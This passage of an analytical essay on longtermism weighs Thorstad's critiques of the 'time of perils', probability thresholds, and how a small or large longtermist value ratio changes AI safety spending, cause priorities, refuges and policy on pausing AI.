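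He also argued that several moderate deductions might together refute longtermism even if no single large one does. Suppose a longtermist thinks that the best long-term spending does 10¹⁵ times as much good as the best short-term spending. A credence of 10⁻⁵ in the time of perils reduces the advantage to 10¹⁰. Doubts about the right moral theory reduce it by another factor of ten or more, and so do doubts about whether the future will be good.

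Only some of these deductions affect the value ratio. Doubts about whether a safety programme works reduce both valuations by the same proportion, and doubts about whether future people count don't apply because longtermist value counts them equally by definition. The ratio does fall with doubts about the size of future populations and their quality of life, and a few such doubts can remove most of a ratio of 25,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance of lasting safety, a 10% chance that the population is then sustained and a 10% chance that life remains as good as it is now. If these are independent and the safe future has value only when all three hold, it adds only 2.5 to the ratio. The same deductions from an estimate of 10⁵² lives would still leave 10⁴⁸.

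In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, posted on the blog Reflective Altruism on 26 December 2025, Thorstad calls Chappell and Adelstein's approach the "nontrivial probability gambit", which means defending a claim by giving it a probability such as 1% instead of offering new evidence. Thorstad compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Critics of the wager reply that another god might punish believers. Thorstad says one could use the same method to propose a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Anyone can invent such claims, so they need arguments about how plausible they are.

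The post adds that strong claims about the distant future should have very low probabilities by default, because many of them compete and most must be false. The time of perils combines several such claims: that risk is now 10% to 20% per century, that it will drop within a few centuries, that it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will stay low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think the combination obviously deserves a probability near 1%, though he doesn't claim that 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵ is obviously right either.

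The value ratio depends heavily on the credence given to a future with low extinction risk. At a credence of 10⁻⁵ in a risk of 0.01% per century, the ratio is 12.5, almost the same as if such a low risk were impossible. At a credence of 1%, it is 284.

There are good reasons to think that 10⁻⁵ is too low. The value ratio doesn't require present risk to be high, so one of the four claims is unnecessary. A later risk of 0.01% per century is also about what Ord estimates for natural dangers, so the safe case requires only that people bring human-made risk close to zero. People will work to survive, whereas nobody is trying to bring about endless carols. The alternative of a 20% risk in every century for ever is also a strong claim about the distant future.

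Chappell replied in the comments that reasonable people start from different views about what is plausible, and that neither side can simply leave all the arguing to the other. He found Shulman's case for expecting stability reasonably plausible. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement but felt confident that 0.5% was too low. Nobody has a method for choosing between 1% and 10%, and the resulting ratios differ by a factor of ten.

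In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) gives a more general reason to doubt that present actions have enormous effects. He argues that the probability of an effect often falls faster than its size grows. If an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty is below one in a million. Historical effects also often fade. For example, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

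Extinction is different because no recovery follows it. *The scope of longtermism* itself accepts asteroid detection as a plausible case in which long-term benefits outweigh short-term ones, at about $7 per expected future life. Uncertainty about risk also weakens the pattern Thorstad describes. If the risk were known to be 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about one in five billion. A 1% credence that there is almost no risk raises that chance to about 1%.

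### When a small credence should guide action

Some people accept this arithmetic and still doubt that they should act on it. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough payoff above a guaranteed modest benefit. Maximizing expected value is fanatical in this sense.

Tarsney shows how the case for longtermism can depend on the chance that later risk is very low. He compares spending on existential risk with spending on global health, using a deliberately low estimate of how much a million dollars can reduce existential risk. If humanity devoted all its labour for a thousand years to surviving that long, it could surely raise its chance of doing so by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. On this estimate, if humanity never settles other star systems,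 spending on existential risk does more good than spending on global health only if later risk is below about one in a million per century.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. He starts from a pessimistic view in which humanity stays on Earth and faces a risk of 0.1% a year. He adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the annual risk is at most one in a million. That combined chance of one in a million is enough to make the long-term spending 47 times as good as spending on global health. Adding small chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of digital minds raises the ratio to about 160 billion.

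Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who maximizes expected value. But it may depend on a combination of events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He suggests measuring this dependence by removing the best and worst outcomes, up to some probability, and seeing how much must be removed before the decision changes. On more optimistic assumptions, in which a million dollars cuts the risk by one in ten million and each favourable condition is more likely than not, one might have to ignore outcomes with a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more to change the decision.

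Much of the improbability in Tarsney's example comes from the small size of the donation. This part doesn't affect the value ratio, because a donor has the same tiny chance of preventing extinction whether or not they count future generations. The two valuations differ because of the further chance that humanity, once saved, will last. If that chance is 1% or 10%, it is small but not tiny, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely.

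A large programme's chance of both preventing extinction and leading to lasting safety can still be fairly ordinary. If the programme cuts extinction risk by one percentage point, that chance is one in 10,000 with a 1% credence in lasting safety, and one in 1,000 with a 10% credence. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, point out that people wear seat belts to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death.

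Some writers have proposed ignoring probabilities below a fixed threshold. Reflective Altruism lists thresholds of one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. The one-percentage-point programme's chance of success exceeds all three. Tarsney's million-dollar donation has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing extinction, which exceeds only Monton's threshold. With a 1% credence in safety, the chance that the donation prevents extinction and a safe future follows is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is below Monton's threshold too. Under his rule, the donor could count the benefit to people alive today but not the benefit of a long and safe future. Thorstad expects this problem to get worse as longtermists appeal to more small probabilities at once.

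Applying thresholds like these to a whole programme gives a different result from applying them separately to each of the donations that make it up. Greaves and MacAskill therefore apply them to what society can do. They think $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI.

A person who dislikes relying on unlikely outcomes may still treat a 1% credence in safety, meaning that humanity doesn't face persistent high risk, differently from a 10% credence. Even at 10%, humanity is more likely than not to die out within 400 years, and nearly all the expected value comes from the one case in ten where it is safe. Tarsney's method of removing extreme outcomes gives a rough idea of the difference between the two credences. If one ignores the longest-lasting 1% of possible futures, the ratio falls from 284 back to about 12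 at a 1% credence, and from 2,700 to about 1,800 at 10%.

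## What the size of the gap changes in spending, priorities and policy

A gap between two people's valuations of a safety programme changes whether they agree to fund it only when the programme's cost falls between those valuations. Two people can therefore disagree 25,000-fold about what the programme is worth and both vote to fund it, while a twelvefold difference can be enough to put two others on opposite sides. The practical importance of the gap depends on how effective the programme is and what else the money could buy.

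### Break-even risk reductions

Suppose the US government considers a $34 billion AI safety programme, about 0.1% of a year's GDP. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. For these Americans, the break-even risk reduction, meaning the smallest cut in the chance of extinction that would justify the programme's cost, is therefore one in 100,000.

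Counting future Americans divides the break-even risk reduction by the value ratio. If the population stays constant and extinction risk stays at 20% per century, the ratio is about 12, and the programme breaks even at a reduction of one in 1.2 million. If risk instead falls to 0.01% per century after the AI transition, the programme breaks even at one in 2.5 billion.

A programme is worth funding under all three calculations if it cuts the risk by more than one in 100,000. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, that is one ten-thousandth of the risk. Most people who think safety research works at all would probably expect $34 billion to achieve more than this, and they can support the programme without deciding how long they think humanity will last.

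A larger ratio does less to persuade someone who doubts that the research works. Nobody can measure a change of one in 2.5 billion, and some programmes might increase the danger. Nielsen, for example, fears that alignment work could do so by speeding up AI development. The ratio multiplies harm as well as benefit, so it cannot justify a programme that does more harm than good on average.

### How much to spend in total

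Break-even figures show whether a programme is worth having, but not when a government should stop adding more. Jones's model of safety spending can supply a stopping point. Jones tries only a modest concern for future people, but multiplying the model's value of life by the value ratio extends it to a full longtermist valuation. With the units corrected and Jones's other main assumptions unchanged, the best share of GDP to spend each year for ten years, s, satisfies

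e^(6.93s) = 0.423 × p × k × (1 − s)²

Here p is the AI risk in percent and k is the value ratio. The left side rises with spending because each additional dollar removes less risk. The right side falls because the more consumption people give up, the more they value what is left.

| Value ratio, k | Best spending at 10% AI risk | AI risk left | Best spending at 1% AI risk | AI risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
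| 1 (present people only) | 15.8% of GDP | 6.67% | 0 | 1.00% |
| 12 | 41% | 5.29% | 18% | 0.65% |
| 2,500 | 83% | 5.02% | 68% | 0.50% |
| 25,000 | 92% | 5.01% | 83% | 0.50% |

The highest figures are unrealistic as advice, because the model has no minimum that people need to live on and no country could find useful safety work for four-fifths of its economy. The diminishing returns are more informative. At a 10% risk, raising the ratio from 1 to 12 adds spending worth about 25% of GDP and removes a further 1.4 percentage points of risk. Raising it from 12 to 2,500 adds another 42% of GDP but removes less than 0.3 points, because little removable risk is left.

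If the risk from AI is 1%, even the narrow gap determines whether to spend anything on safety. In this model, people who count only themselves and their contemporaries should spend nothing, while counting future people makes safety twelve times as valuable and justifies spending 18% of GDP. It also lowers the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from about 2.4% to 0.2%. So even if background extinction risk stays high, someone who thinks AI is only slightly dangerous still has to decide whether future people count.

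In Growiec and Prettner's model of AI risk, a planner acting for all of humanity would accept a one-off chance of immediate extinction only if it were below 0.28%. Even if the probabilities were as low as those of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears of extinction from AI, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger.

Actual spending is so far below these levels that it should increase under either valuation, unless the AI risk is low or safety work is ineffective. Jones blames competition for part of the shortfall. According to Gilson, Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each AI company reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it may be safer than its rivals. As one remedy, he suggests taxing the specialized chips that AI developers use and spending the revenue on safety research.

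### AI safety compared with other causes

AI safety spending is easier to justify for a government that values each life at $10 million than for donors, who can save lives elsewhere for a few thousand dollars. *Our Top Charities*, a list by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the average cost of saving a life at from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets.

In a 2022 forum post, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, the AI forecaster Eli Lifland compared causes using estimates that count only people alive today.

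| Cause | Cost per life saved | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion over 30 years cuts a 10% risk by a relative 1% |
| Animal welfare | $450 | Ten times as effective as global health, after converting animal welfare into human lives |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | About a hundred times as effective as a published estimate |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion cuts a 40% risk of war by a relative 1% |
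| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate at the time |

Lifland's estimate makes AI safety twelve times as cost-effective as global health, even without counting future generations. But it relies on very fragile assumptions about what money can achieve. The AI figure comes from an old estimate by the careers organization 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could cut AI risk by 1%. Lifland had to guess how many years of spending this meant and whether the 1% was relative or absolute. If it was absolute, the cost would fall to about $38 per life.

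The pandemic and nuclear figures are also inconsistent with each other. A cost of $1,000 per life implies that cutting pandemic risk by a relative 1% would cost about $2.4 billion, but the nuclear estimate assumes that the same relative cut in nuclear risk costs $25 billion. If it too cost $2.4 billion, preventing nuclear war would cost about $120 per life and would be more cost-effective than AI safety. The ranking therefore mostly reflects which cost guess was most optimistic.

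In the comments, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, raised the problem of diminishing returns. The first billion dollars might buy a lot of safety, but if tens of billions follow, a further donation might be 10 to 100 times less effective. Todd thought that removing the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion, and the next more than $100 billion. Lifland was less sure that AI safety had any easy early gains, since researchers did not yet agree on how to approach it.

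Spending has since grown about as fast as Todd expected. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Another commenter on Lifland's post suggested that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. A tenfold rise from $100 million a year would then make the last dollar a tenth as effective. Lifland's $375 would become $3,750, which is not reliably better than global health. If the last dollar were a hundredth as effective, the cost would be $37,500.

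Coefficient Giving says it still has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its impact. This is some evidence that returns don't fall steeply, though it comes from an organization describing its own grants.

Returns are falling in global health too. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that GiveWell has lowered its minimum standard of cost-effectiveness by a quarter, and Coefficient Giving has halved its own and will now pay about $100 for a year of healthy life. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites an estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. That much money would raise the cost of saving the next life in every field, and nobody knows where it would rise fastest.

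At the donors' standard of $100 per year of life, the roughly 320 billion years that the present population would lose to extinction are worth $32 trillion. A $34 billion programme would therefore have to cut the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point to be as cost-effective as global health, roughly a hundred times the reduction needed to meet the US government's standard. The required reduction falls to about one in 11,000 with a value ratio of 12, and to about one in 24 million with a ratio of 25,000.

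These thresholds cover the range in which people disagree about what safety work can achieve, so the size of the gap matters more to donors than to governments. Todd thought that making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. Persistent high risk gives a ratio near the bottom of that range. At that ratio, AI safety competes seriously with global health, but clearly beats it only if its returns have not fallen far.

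Lifland was responding to several writers who thought the case for preventing extinction did not need longtermism. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, doubted that the comparison answered any real question. He argued that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages will not calculate years of life, and that an ideal philosopher would first have to settle other problems, such as whether extinction might be partly good because it would end the suffering of farmed animals. His own concern came from the simpler thought that human extinction would be "extra bad" even compared with billions of deaths.

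Lifland replied that people asked to spend their careers on a problem deserve an accurate account of why it might matter most. If extra concern about extinction is part of the reason, advocates should say so. This seems right for donors and people choosing careers, who are comparing one good cause with another. Alexander's point is stronger for the general public, who would otherwise spend most of the money on themselves.

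### Saving lives today and the size of future populations

All these comparisons apply the value ratio to AI safety but count only the present-day benefits of global health. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) question this in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, because saving a life today can also make the population permanently larger.

In the Barro-Becker model, extra people change wages, and therefore family sizes, unless capital grows as well. Alexandrie and Eden therefore consider a combined measure that saves a life and adds one person's share of the world's capital, such as machinery and infrastructure. A mosquito net programme saves a life for about $5,000. Capital earns about $4,000 a year per person, which at a gross return of 10% implies a stock of $40,000 per person. The combined measure therefore costs $45,000 and permanently increases the population by one part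 in eight billion.

With an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, $100 spent on the combined measure adds about 275 billion lives, while $100 spent on biosecurity saves 200 million. The combined measure therefore looks around a thousand times better.

That advantage comes almost entirely from a pessimistic view of biosecurity. Saving 200 million out of 10²⁴ future lives for $100 is equivalent to paying about $60 million per present life. If AI safety costs $3,750 per present life, it is twelve times as cost-effective as the $45,000 measure. At $37,500, the two are nearly equal. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their estimate literally, since it assumes that today's pattern of family decisions will continue indefinitely and that recipients will invest wealth that others would have consumed.

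If two measures both have effects that last until extinction, the length of the future doesn't affect their ranking. A longtermist then has to compare their costs per present life, just as someone who counts only present people does.

### Whether longtermism asks too much of governments

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base policy on the longtermist valuation, because it "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept almost any sacrifice by its citizens for a tiny reduction in risk. It could pay scientists high salaries to stay out of fields that are even slightly dangerous. It could build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently isolated, training to restart civilization. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would soon remove it from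 office.

Persistent high risk weakens this objection but does not answer it. In the extended version of Jones's model, even a ratio of 12 implies spending 41% of GDP when AI risk is 10%, and no electorate would tolerate that for ten years.

Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund every measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They claim this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. The best measures, such as AI safety research and early detection of new diseases, already pass the test because they save so many people alive today. Further measures achieve less, partly because they overlap. The proposal does not depend on a small gap, since Shulman expects humanity to reach lasting safety.

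To illustrate the overlap, they imagine a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, adding the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

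Jones's model allows a rough test of Shulman and Thornley's claim. At a 10% AI risk, spending justified by present lives removes two-thirds of the risk that money can remove, compared with 94% at a ratio of 12. That is most of the benefit, but "almost as much" overstates it. At a 1% risk, spending justified by present lives removes nothing, so the claim is much less secure for someone who thinks the danger is small. Their claim would hold up better if the first few billion dollars were far more effective than Jones assumes, which is plausible for a field that has had so little money.

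Ord disputed the charge of overshooting in an online discussion of the chapter. In many moral traditions, it is especially bad to be the generation that ends a chain of some 10,000 generations. Neither that belief nor the view that people matter equally whenever they live requires unlimited sacrifice. Most people think that foreigners matter as much as their neighbours, yet they accept limits on what a government may take from its citizens to help them. A longtermist can accept the same limits and also allow for moral uncertainty and for what voters will support.

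As evidence, Ord pointed to his own proposal in *The Precipice*. He estimates that the world spends less than a thousandth of one percent of its output on existential risk, and suggests raising this at least a hundredfold, until it exceeds spending on ice cream, with 1% of output as a possible long-term goal. Shulman and Thornley's package costs up to $400 billion over ten years, or a little over 0.1% of US GDP each year, so the two proposed budgets are broadly similar in size.

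Shulman and Thornley replied that they were criticizing only the best-known argument, which relies on the huge number of possible future people. They agreed that other longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but objected that those arguments do not specify how much risk reduction a government should demand for each billion dollars.

The ordinary test has the advantage that officials who use it will set similar standards, since the US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life runs from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Longtermists who disagree about later extinction risk could set standards thousands of times apart. Ord's limits on sacrifice would prevent the most extreme demands, but an official would still need some other method to choose between programmes.

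One participant in the discussion objected that cost-benefit analysis bores or repels many voters and politicians. Shulman and Thornley answered that cost-benefit analysis is a rule for deciding which measures to fund, and that advocates may also use longtermist arguments to win support for those measures. But they ask longtermists to commit to the rule in politics. Otherwise, the public may suspect that longtermists would impose heavier burdens once in power, and may refuse to cooperate even on measures that benefit everyone.

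### Where the recommendations still differ

The clearest disagreement is over refuges, which would protect a small group of people through a catastrophe so they could rebuild. Suppose a refuge costs $1.65 billion, holds 10,000 people and has a 1% chance of being needed. Even if it is certain to work, it saves only 100 present lives in expectation, at $16.5 million each, so it fails the ordinary test.

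For a longtermist, the refuge would be a bargain even under persistent high risk. If the survivors took 500 years to restore the population and faced a 20% extinction risk each century, they would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving that long. Humanity could then expect another 450 years. Allowing for the 1% chance that anyone needs the refuge, it saves about 12 billion years of life, at roughly 14 cents each. The cost would exceed Coefficient Giving's $100 standard only if the refuge had less than about a one-in-700 chance of working. Refuges are less promising against AI than against disease or nuclear winter, since a hostile AI could search for survivors.

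Shulman and Thornley would have the government fund refuges based on what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. US agencies have sometimes counted what people would pay to help others, for example to make buildings accessible to wheelchair users. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

Some evidence suggests that people could come to support this. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. However, people who agree with a statement in a survey may not be willing to pay a tax to act on it.

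The two valuations also give different relative weights to different dangers. On Ord's estimates, a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening this century but only a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity's future, while AI has a 10% chance of destroying it. If a war would kill five billion people and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, a relative 1% cut in AI risk saves about three times as many present lives as the same cut in nuclear risk. On the longtermist valuation, assuming that the population recovers from any war short of an existential catastrophe, the AI cut is nearly 30 times as valuable when the ratio between the two valuations is 12, and about 100 times when it is 2,500 or more. Most of the proportional change in priorities therefore happens while the gap is still narrow.

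Longtermists and people who value only the present population also disagree about slowing AI down. If AI would greatly extend life, a year's delay benefits people alive today only if it lowers extinction risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. A longtermist gives less weight to deaths during the delay, because new people will be born to enjoy the longer lives. Even if the year of waiting counts for nothing, for a longtermist the main harm is another year of exposure to other dangers, or about 0.22 percentage points at a background risk of 20% per century. A one-year pause that cut AI risk by 0.5 percentage points would therefore be worthwhile to a longtermist but harmful to the present population, whether or not later centuries turned out to be safe.
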